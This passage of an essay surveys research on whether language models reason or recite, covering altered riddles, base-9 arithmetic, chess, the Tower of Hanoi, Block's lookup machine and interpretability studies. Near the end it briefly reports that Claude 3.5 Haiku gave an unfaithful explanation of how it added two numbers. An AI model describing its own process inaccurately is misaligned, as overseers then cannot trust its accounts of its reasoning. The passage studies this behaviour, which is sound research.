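
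The counting explanation doesn't account for everything. Moving the blank in a digit matrix adds nothing to count, but GPT-4's score still fell by 33 points when the blank was moved. The experiment with code can't show why GPT-3 failed, since GPT-3 couldn't run code. Researchers could have asked text-davinci-003 to compare positions with the numbers already filled in, but OpenAI had shut the model down by the time the reply appeared.

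### Replications and newer models

De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the original experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, a model anyone can download, so that others can check their results. They confirmed the main findings for the digit matrices and the stories, but Mixtral didn't beat people on the letter strings, where Hodel and West had challenged the original result.

Tests on other people and models have given mixed results. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) found that children and adults easily carried analogies over to unfamiliar material, while the models it tested did not. According to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, Musker and colleagues found that Claude 3 matched people on analogies based on word meanings, but GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-405B fell short. Researchers have also looked for an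 explanation inside models, where *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports mechanisms that resemble symbol processing.

In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the shuffled-alphabet problems to five newer models, with 600 problems for each step size:

| Model | One step | Two steps |
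|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People averaged 51.5% on the two-step problems in Webb and colleagues' study. This is much lower than one would expect from Hodel and West's students, who did almost as well on the altered problems as on the originals. Webb had predicted that people would also struggle with the altered problems, and the people in his own sample did.

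GPT-5.4's scores show that a language model can solve these problems almost perfectly. Long and colleagues don't mention giving the models tools for running code, so GPT-5.4 probably counted by working through the problems in text, which hadn't been enough for GPT-4. Several of the other models still struggled to replace a letter that didn't belong. On the two-step version, Kimi-K3 got 48% of these right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Some of their answers may have followed another valid rule, as most of GPT-4's did, but the scoring accepted only one answer.

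Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet, and similar problems had been online since 2023. A new alphabet for each problem would have made it easier to tell whether the models had learned to handle any alphabet or had become familiar with this one.

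## Altered problems and problems no one had solved

Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet is an example of a general method for telling recall from reasoning. A tester takes a problem that a model could answer from memory, changes it so that the remembered answer is wrong, and checks whether the model's answer changes too. Researchers have done this with sums, riddles, chess positions and encyclopedia articles. Most of these studies date from after OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3, so the evidence is mainly about its successors.

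### Measuring the loss

To check for contamination, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI set aside the test questions that shared long runs of words with GPT-3's training text, then scored the model on the rest. Outsiders can rarely repeat this check because they don't have the training text. The check can also miss memorisation because it compares scores on different questions. If the questions set aside were harder than the rest, memorisation could have raised GPT-3's score on them to match its score on the others.

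Altered problems avoid both difficulties, because the tester compares each problem with its own altered version. The basic measure is the loss in accuracy:

L = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the altered problems

When problems are altered, a model that relied entirely on recall would lose nearly all of its score, while one that worked out every answer would lose nothing, provided the altered problems were no harder than the originals. That is difficult to guarantee, so the tester should also give both sets to people and subtract their loss from the model's. If a model falls from 90% to 60% and people lose 25 points on the same problems, the change probably made the problems harder, and only 5 points of the model's 30-point loss are left to explain by recall.

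### Sums in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues altered 11 tasks this way. They swapped the knights and bishops in chess openings, moved well-known tunes into other keys, and invented a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero.

Arithmetic is the clearest case. In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. Base 9 has no digit for nine, so the number after 8 is written 10. In base 9, 7 + 2 is therefore 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next column, 1 + 2 + 6, also gives 10, so the answer is 100. Someone who understands addition can follow the usual steps and carry sooner, but someone relying on the memorised answer of 89 will get it wrong.

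Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2. The models usually beat chance on the altered tasks but did much worse than on the originals, and in arithmetic some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. To check that the models had understood the change, the researchers also asked simple questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so it mostly understood the new rules but still had trouble applying them.

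All the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to ordinary arithmetic, but 8 and 16 are common in computing and so in training text. This suggests that accuracy depended on how often a base appeared in that text. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Models that were better at the original tasks were mostly better at the altered ones too. That would be surprising if the original skill were pure memory, so the results don't show that the models only recited. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can do some reasoning and some reciting. They expect that people would manage most of the altered tasks given enough time, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test the 2020 GPT-3, which had added two-digit numbers perfectly in base 10.

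### Other reasons for a loss

Even base 9 isn't exactly as hard as base 10, since its sums tend to have more digits, and base 11 needs an extra symbol for ten. A musician naming the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first remember it in the usual key and then convert it, which takes two steps instead of one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, had a language model rewrite tests of computer programs, then asked seven models to predict what the programs would output. All seven scored 3 to 9 points lower on the rewritten tests, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. But the new tests may simply have been harder. The researchers describe them as logically identical to the old ones, yet they had told the rewriting model to design more complex cases.

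Altered problems can also be oddly worded, and a model may fail because of the wording rather than the change in meaning. GPT-3 once gave a different jury size because of a stray space. A tester can check for this by rewording the original problems without changing their answers. If accuracy falls as much as it did on the altered problems, the wording is probably the cause.

A third possibility is that the model takes the change for a typo and answers the question it thinks the tester meant, as GPT-4o may have done with the broken puns. People might do the same with an old riddle that mentions a railroad crossing and then asks, "Can you spell that without any R's?" The answer is to spell the word "that". If the question says "T's" instead, a helpful reader might assume a typo. The tester can warn the model that the questions are meant as written, or ask it to repeat the detail that changed.

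A model can also look better than it is by undoing the change to a problem. In one of Wu and colleagues' logic tasks, a model could have turned an argument about headphones back into a familiar one about dogs and given the memorized answer, which would still have been correct.

### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes after Sunday.

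The researchers asked nine models each of the 60 questions ten times, in separate conversations and with the models' extended reasoning switched off. They also tested 100 people at Princeton University. To measure memorisation, they showed each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

| | Real riddles | Lookalikes | Loss in points | Riddles continued almost word for word |
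|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 47.3 | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 43.2 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 38.7 | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 22.8 | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 23.0 | 10% |
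| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 34.2 | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | −30.0 | |

People found the lookalikes much easier than the riddles, so difficulty can't explain why the models did worse on them. Some of the lookalikes are odd. One asks what has cities, houses, forests, trees, water and fish, and the expected answer is Earth. But people coped with the odd ones, so oddness can't explain much of the models' drop in accuracy either.

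When the models got a lookalike wrong, they had looked for a trick in 90.8% of cases. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the lookalike. This is strong evidence that recall interfered with solving the lookalikes, though some models may have treated the changes as mistakes and corrected them. The models were told to give one definitive answer to a "word problem" and were not warned that the questions might differ from familiar ones.

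Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but its score fell by only 10 points, so a model that has memorized a riddle can still detect when a question differs from it. The other eight models averaged only about 46% on the lookalikes.

The comparison slightly favours people. Each person answered three riddles and three lookalikes in one sitting, which could have alerted them that some questions had no trick, while the models saw every question alone. The researchers also left out answers from people who already knew a riddle. A tendency to take questions literally may explain some of people's success on the lookalikes, but not all of it, because they looked for a trick in 63% of the real riddles and only 12% of the lookalikes. The models looked for one in 83% of the riddles and 50% of the lookalikes.

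A model that expects a trick because a question looks like a riddle is responding to what the question resembles, which is pattern matching as this debate usually understands it. Doing so may still be rational, an objection Fascendini and colleagues consider, because questions that look like riddles nearly always have a trick.

### Invented names and changed numbers

Riddles are an extreme case, because models have often seen both the question and its answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to ordinary reading. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo space programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article with invented names and different numbers and dates. Rules kept the new versions consistent, so if an article said that 14 casualties included 9 injured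 and 5 dead, the new numbers had to add up too.

The nine models lost between 1.3 and 5.3 points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate nearly doubled, from 4.3% to 7.7%. The losses were larger, from 6.5 to 8.1 points across all nine models, on questions that required some reasoning and whose answers changed with the names or numbers. The largest drop on any one type of question was 15.7 points, for a small model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, on inferences that involved no calculation.

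The models' wrong answers about the invented articles were almost never the true facts from the real ones, as they often should have been if the models had been reciting. On the reasoning questions, only 1.0–3.2% of each model's wrong answers matched the real fact. So familiar names made the questions easier in some other way. This may resemble the content effects that Lampinen and colleagues found in logic problems, which people show too. Tighidet and colleagues didn't test people, so it isn't clear whether the models' losses were larger than a human reader's would be.

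Claude Sonnet 4.6 still correctly answered more than nine in ten of the questions about invented articles. Some of the answers were the same as for the real articles, but it can't have remembered the ones that depended on invented names and numbers. Some of these questions only required finding a stated fact, but others required calculating with dates or numbers that nobody had combined before.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three small models derived from DeepSeek's R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models could solve some school maths problems without writing any steps, which might mean that they had memorised the answers. The researchers took only those problems, in 11 languages, and changed one number in each.

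Without written steps, the models gave the old answer to about 30% of the changed problems. When the 32-billion-parameter model could write out its reasoning, it gave the old answer to fewer than 20% in most languages. These figures overstate recall, because about a tenth of the changed problems had the same answer as before, and Liu and colleagues counted a match if any of ten attempts gave the old answer. They conclude that the models "largely recompute solutions".

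Changing the number doesn't establish this on its own, because they counted how often the model repeated the old answer, not how often it got the new one right. A wild guess would therefore have counted as recomputing. In their second test, they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and the largest model still solved 81% of the English ones without written steps and 99% with them. That makes it unlikely that the model was matching the exact wording, though it could have learned the answer to a problem in more than one form.

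### Chess positions that nobody plays

David Chalmers listed chess among the things GPT-3 could do, though not especially well. Chess suits this kind of test because the rules stay the same however strange the position is. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in three sets of 500 positions. The first set came from openings that masters have played at least 1,000 times. For the second, the researchers started from a normal board and made ten random moves for each side. For the third, they placed pieces at random.

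Google's Gemini 3 Flash, set to its lowest level of reasoning, suggested an illegal move in 0.2% of the well-known positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves, and 51.6% of the random boards. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%.

Pleiss and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that the models hadn't fully learned the rules, since someone who knows how a bishop moves knows it on any board. Gemini's figures support this claim better than Claude's, because the researchers counted badly written answers as illegal moves, and these made up nearly half of Claude's illegal moves but very few of Gemini's. But they found the same pattern when they read the moves from another part of each reply, in a different notation.

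Random boards may also make legality harder to judge. For instance, the player to move can already be in check, which makes most normally legal moves illegal. Pleiss and colleagues correctly argue that checking a move is still a short, fixed procedure, but they didn't ask people to play from the same boards, which would have shown how much harder the procedure becomes.

Pleiss and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with minimal and moderate reasoning. They measured how much each move damaged the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. More reasoning cut the average damage by 77% in the well-known positions and 65% on the random boards. Because the percentage was lower on the random boards, they suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. This interpretation seems strange, because the random boards, where memorisation could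 help least, had the largest absolute improvement, from about 850 to 299. An average of 299 is still poor play, roughly equivalent to losing a bishop or knight on every move.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Making a familiar puzzle bigger is another way to test a model beyond what it remembers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, did this with models trained to write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255.

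The models solved small puzzles but almost none once the puzzles grew large enough. Claude's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at about 8 disks. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including a step-by-step method for solving the puzzle in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

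The obvious objection is that a longer puzzle gives more chances to slip. If a solver gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, it will finish the 5-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the 8-disk puzzle 8% of the time, and the 10-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, almost never. Its accuracy would collapse even though it followed the right method throughout, and telling it the method again wouldn't help. But this doesn't explain why Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

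*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a different test, meant to avoid the excessive length of the original. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to write a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks instead of listing all 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded. The paper describes this testing as preliminary and presents the result as a sign that the models' reasoning was intact. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. The models had probably seen the program many times and could have reproduced it from memory.

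The same paper argues more convincingly that a long solution doesn't make a problem hard. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to determine, while some puzzles with short solutions take a lot of searching to solve. This may explain why Claude could write out 31 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested instead that the web has fewer examples of the larger river crossings. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them because the puzzles differ in both respects.

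*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. Failing those shouldn't count against a model, but the mistake doesn't affect the results for the Tower of Hanoi or for the smaller crossings that Claude failed.

The Apple results are good evidence that models in early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long procedures in writing. They are much weaker evidence that the models weren't reasoning, especially since nobody tested whether people could write out several hundred moves of the same puzzles without a mistake.

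### Problems with no answer to remember

When a model solves an altered problem, there is always some doubt about how similar the problem was to its training text. Open research problems remove most of that doubt because no text contains the answer. The best models of 2026 have solved some open problems in mathematics, and proof-checking software has verified some of their proofs.

The models surely recombined techniques from their training text, which a sceptic might count against them, but human mathematicians also recombine techniques they have learned. The combination was new, and every step had to follow from the ones before it. If reasoning means working out an answer by steps that also work on unfamiliar cases, these proofs seem to qualify. Selective reporting matters less here than it did with jokes and transcripts. The companies may have tried many problems and published only their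 successes, which would make the models seem more reliable than they are, but a lucky guess is very unlikely to produce a proof that a computer accepts.

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning on unfamiliar problems by putting the player in small game-like environments without explaining the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all of them, while the leading models at the time scored under 1%. Low scores on a test like this can go out of date within months. Later scores are also weaker evidence of how models handle unfamiliar problems, because developers can train on similar games once the test is public.

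Current models can still be inconsistent on easy questions, as Kelly and colleagues found with Humanity's First Exam. This fits with the proofs, because a model needs to find a proof only once, and it or a checker can throw away failed attempts, whereas consistency requires succeeding every time. Also, 73% of the wrong answers on the exam came from misreading pictures rather than from failures of inference.

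Current models can therefore work out things that nobody knew, but some of them miss that a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and stays one night leaves on Monday. The models in the riddle study had extended reasoning switched off, so they had to answer almost at once, while a model searching for a proof can write at length.

### Why this doesn't settle the case of GPT-3

The proofs of 2026 refute the claim that no language model could ever reason. Some of GPT-3's critics came close to saying this, and they were wrong. But GPT-3 may have lacked an ability that later models have. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, while the newer models have had further training, much of it on problems with checkable answers, and can write far more before they answer. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 used an average of about 17,000 tokens per random chess board, roughly eight times as many as GPT-3 could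 handle at once.

The failures don't carry over to GPT-3 either. An instruction-tuned model may treat the cowboy question as a trick because it is tuned to give the answer the user seems to want. A base model might continue the question with a list of other riddles, which wouldn't show whether it could solve this one.

The random sums that Brown and colleagues gave the original GPT-3 in 2020 are the closest thing to an altered-problem test of that model. Its success with three-digit numbers is better evidence against pure recall than any of the published jokes. But it did much worse with longer numbers, and nobody gave people the same sums to do in their heads. We would have learned more from base-9 sums or riddles without tricks, given with worked examples to show the format. The model is no longer available to the public, so only OpenAI could run those tests now, if it still has a copy.

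## Whether behaviour is enough, and what models' internal workings show

All the tests so far judge a model by what it writes. Some philosophers think such tests can never settle whether a system reasons, because a process without reasoning could produce the same answers. If they are right, researchers would have to look inside the model, which they can now do to a limited extent.

### Block's stored conversations

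The best-known argument for this view comes from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block. Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour of typed conversation. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, so a very large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. They might base the machine's replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with it and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

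Block's imagined machine, which takes its replies from a list written by programmers, would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but we can't judge from it how good he is at chess.

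Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many courses on the philosophy of AI start from this position. Block's view resembles Regina Rini's remark that when GPT-3 speaks, "it is only us speaking".

But Block thinks a machine that learned and solved problems by general methods would have intelligence of its own, rather than just repeating its makers'. It wouldn't need to work like a human brain, since Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent. So his argument shows that one kind of process isn't intelligent, and leaves open whether GPT-3 used that kind.

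### Could anyone build the machine?

Block estimated that an hour-long test would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that this doesn't matter because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as simply the capacity to give sensible replies, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

The dispute about GPT-3 concerns a real machine, though, so it matters whether Block's machine could actually exist. Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable but argues that good answers can still be overwhelming evidence that a system is not such a machine.

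The first is about sampling. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. If a tester picks k conversations at random, the chance that the machine responds sensibly in more than three-quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). For 1,000 conversations, that is about 1 in 10²⁷. A good result on a random sample is therefore strong evidence of how the machine would do in conversations nobody tried.

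The second step limits how many conversations the machine could store. English text carries roughly one bit per character, because much of it is predictable, so the number of likely conversations doubles with each extra character. Shieber allows the machine 10²⁰⁰ bits of storage, far above an estimate of what the universe could hold. Even that runs out at about 670 characters, less than a minute of speech. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowers the limit to about 27 seconds by accounting for the time signals need to cross such a huge memory.

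The same calculation shows that GPT-3 couldn't have been looking up every prompt in a complete list. If each of its 175 billion parameters takes up 16 bits, the model holds 2.8 trillion bits, or slightly more than 2⁴¹. That is too few to store even one bit for every likely text of more than about 41 characters, or eight words.

This doesn't show that GPT-3 reasoned, because a smaller table could cover a particular test. There are only a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000, and a list of the answers would fit easily into GPT-3's parameters. Brown and colleagues provide better evidence against a stored list, because they found hardly any of their test sums in the training text. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table ending at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Testers therefore need problems outside any list the model could have seen.

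Block also described a machine that would need much less storage. It would combine a few stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, such as asking about the user's father whenever the user mentions him. People get bored and misread things, so a machine that only had to do as well as people might be able to make many mistakes too. Such a machine is closer to what GPT-3's critics suspected than a complete table is, and Shieber's calculation doesn't exclude it, because one template can cover a huge number of conversations.

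Altered problems can still expose a model that relies on templates. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) takes a similar position. Some behavioural tests couldn't distinguish Block's machine from a genuine speaker, but behaviour can be evidence about the process that produces it.

### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system that learns only from text can't learn what the text means. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay about the debate that followed, explains their thought experiment, in which two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually cuts one person off and replies in that person's place.

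Bender and Koller think the octopus might manage small talk but would fail if the other person sent instructions for a coconut catapult and asked for an opinion, or said a bear was chasing her and asked what to do with two sticks. Their reason is that it has never connected words such as "coconut" with anything outside the messages. They gave similar prompts to GPT-2, which did badly. GPT-2 also failed at simple arithmetic, which they argued was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only from text.

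GPT-3 soon showed that the claim about arithmetic was wrong. Gwern Branwen gave it Bender and Koller's arithmetic questions, and it answered them correctly. The random sums in OpenAI's paper are better evidence. With some extra prompting, GPT-3 also gave Branwen reasonable advice about the bear. *To Dissect an Octopus* objects that the bear was an illustration, not a test, and that recalling the usual advice is very different from improvising in an emergency. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the arithmetic.

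The essay also criticises the experiments with GPT-2, because a program trained to continue web text has no particular reason to produce good advice or true statements. BERT, an earlier Google model, gave "robin" and "bird" as the two most likely words to complete "A robin is not a". It may not have understood "not". But people also write about surprising things more than obvious ones, so "pigs fly" may be more common in text than "pigs walk", and a good predictor of text would reflect that.

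Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and explain away every success, in which case they can't learn from any test. At a 2015 symposium, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) as a test of common sense, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". Models later scored over 90%, and researchers found that the questions were easier than intended, so her answer had some merit in this case.

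Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, their argument has little bearing on deduction, since a person can draw valid conclusions about a wumpus without knowing what one is. It matters more for problems that involve physical objects, such as the gumball-moving problem that GPT-3 failed to solve.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic" means random. They used the phrase for a system that strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about the harms of large models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they pick up from the web. It also warns that people read meaning into fluent text, and that warning applies to the user who saw "total understanding" in GPT-3's joke about blargs.

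As a description of how a model works, the phrase goes beyond what anyone knew. *Representation in large language models* points out that describing the task a model solves does not establish which algorithm it uses. For example, a model could predict the end of a sum by recalling the answer or by adding the numbers.

### Having an ability and displaying it

Both sides have explained away awkward results by separating what a system can do from what it does. Block calls the first a capacity and the second a disposition. A system has a disposition if input i leads to output o, and a capacity if input i leads to output o when the system is also in some internal state s. A paralysed person has the capacity to answer questions but not the disposition, because they would answer only if their muscles worked.

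For a base model, the closest thing to s is the rest of the prompt. The 2020 GPT-3 did much better on maths problems when the examples in its prompt showed the working, so tests without the working had underestimated its capacity. But s must not include the answer. A person needs functioning muscles to answer a question but still has to know what to say, whereas in Alex Turner's interview about the bullet, the prompt ruled out every answer but one.

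A model can also hold information that it doesn't act on. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small models to play noughts and crosses and then showed them boards that can't occur in a real game. To test whether the models represented the difference, they used a probe, which is a simple classifier that receives only a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text). The probe separated possible boards from impossible ones perfectly, but the models kept playing on the impossible boards as if they were possible.

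Probes can also mislead in other ways. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, trained a probe on the activations of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. It separated questions that need reasoning from questions that need factual recall with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only the words of the questions got 96%. The probe may therefore mostly have been detecting the different vocabulary of maths problems and trivia questions, rather than different processes in the model.

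### Tracing an answer through the layers

To find out what a model uses to produce its answers, researchers have to change something inside it and see how the answers change. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Individual neurons in the model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for them made up of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas.

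For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features had strengthened others in producing the answer. The graph describes the replacement model, not the original, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

Haiku completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

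This is good evidence of a two-step inference, because we would not expect a memorised sentence about Dallas to change in that way. Haiku also carried out both steps before writing a word. But the graph showed a shortcut alongside the two steps, so even this one answer involved both inference and association.

The researchers also asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line ended with "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it started that line. Changing the features at that point changed the ending. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. A model that plans this way might also be able to steer the setup of a joke towards a punchline, though a rhyme is a much simpler target.

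Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The graphs also don't explain attention, the part of the model that moves information from one word to another, because the replacement model copies the original's attention patterns. So these examples show that a language model can make inferences and plan ahead internally, but not how often it does.

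*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, whose authors include Taylor Webb of the UCLA analogy tests, examined how models handle more abstract rules. The models had to continue patterns of arbitrary words, such as "A B A", where the third word repeats the first. Some attention heads, the units that move information between words, represented each word by its role in the pattern. Others predicted which role came next, and a third group, in later layers, retrieved the word that filled it. The roles work like variables in algebra. This supports Webb's view that models can form abstract rules, although these patterns are far simpler than most analogies.

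Nagar and Tan found less abstraction in their models. The models chose a best move on at most 8% of boards before training and on 27% to 76% afterwards, depending on the model and the setting. When the researchers broke the activations down into features, whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed stood out clearly, but strategy, such as having to block the opponent, did not. The best model's accuracy also fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board with typed characters instead of describing it in words.

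Nagar and Tan conclude that the models had mainly learned to make better use of information already in the prompt. This conclusion may be too negative. On boards with five or more legal moves, the best model chose a best move 64% of the time, compared with 39% for random play. Something in the model must have tracked which moves were good, even if they didn't find it.

### If people match patterns too

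The argument that GPT-3 merely matched patterns relies on the assumption that people do something better. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this assumption by giving 46 language models 433 short questions about everyday events. They also had 142 people answer 55 of the questions each. In one question, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. The answer is north, because turning around doesn't change where Ali or the painting is.

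People got 71% of the questions right. They did better when the thing to the north was a city than when it was a painting, though the logic is identical. Many of the models had trouble with the same questions. Across question types, the scores of Google's Gemma 4 12B model had a correlation of 0.89 with people's.

Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of people and repeated the questions they had got wrong. People tended to give the same wrong answers again, and even wrote justifications for them.

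The researchers then looked for the source of the resemblance inside 15 of the models. For each question, they wrote some versions with a change that should affect the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and others with a change that shouldn't, such as replacing "painting" with "mountain". They copied the activity of one attention head at a time from a changed version into the original and measured the effect on the answer. From this they could tell which heads were more sensitive to the abstract relation and which to the particular content.

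Finally, the researchers switched off some of the models' attention heads. Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly made the models' answers less like people's, while switching off the abstract ones had less effect than switching off heads at random. The models contained abstract representations, but their human-like pattern of answers depended mainly on the content-sensitive parts.

Studdiford and Lupyan infer that people also rely heavily on pattern matching. The experiment is much stronger evidence about the models than about people, because only the models had parts switched off. A model trained on human writing could also reproduce human errors by a different process.

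Some answers counted as errors may also be reasonable. In one question, stew is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the stew gets either warmer or colder. Fewer than 1% of people gave the intended answer, "colder". But a writer would have little reason to mention the stove unless someone was going to heat the stew, just as the drinker's cold in the cranberry juice story hints at danger. When the question used coffee instead of stew, 79% answered "colder", perhaps because people don't usually heat coffee on a stove. The content clearly affected people's answers, but using background knowledge to guess what a story implies can be a kind of reasoning.

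If people do answer everyday questions by matching patterns, finding that GPT-3 did so wouldn't distinguish it from us, or show that it could reason in the sense of using steps that work on unfamiliar cases. People can also do more than match patterns. As Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge, someone who gives the wrong answer about the painting can stop, think and see the mistake. The useful comparison is whether GPT-3 could also correct a wrong first answer this way. It did better on maths problems after examples with written steps, which suggests that it sometimes could. But it still often failed on the same problems, so it seems to have been much less reliable than a careful adult.

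The best models in the study fit the pattern less well. GPT-5.2 got 87% right and DeepSeek-R1 90%, partly by avoiding mistakes that people make. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't inspect how the models did this. They suspect these models are better at matching patterns, not more abstract, but have no direct evidence for this.

### Does written reasoning show the real process?

A model's chain of thought is easier to examine than its internal workings, but it may not show how the model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers should judge reasoning by its written steps. They want the steps to be valid, meaning that each follows from what came before, and faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually reached the answer. Saparov and He's proof checker tested only validity, and a proof can be valid even if the model settled on its answer first and wrote the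 proof to fit.

Anthropic's tracing found a clear example of an unfaithful explanation. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. *how a llm thinks*, a blog post about the study, calls this a lack of "meta-cognition", or knowledge of one's own thinking. The result is also a reason not to take GPT-3's failures to carry a 1 as proof that it was using the school method badly.

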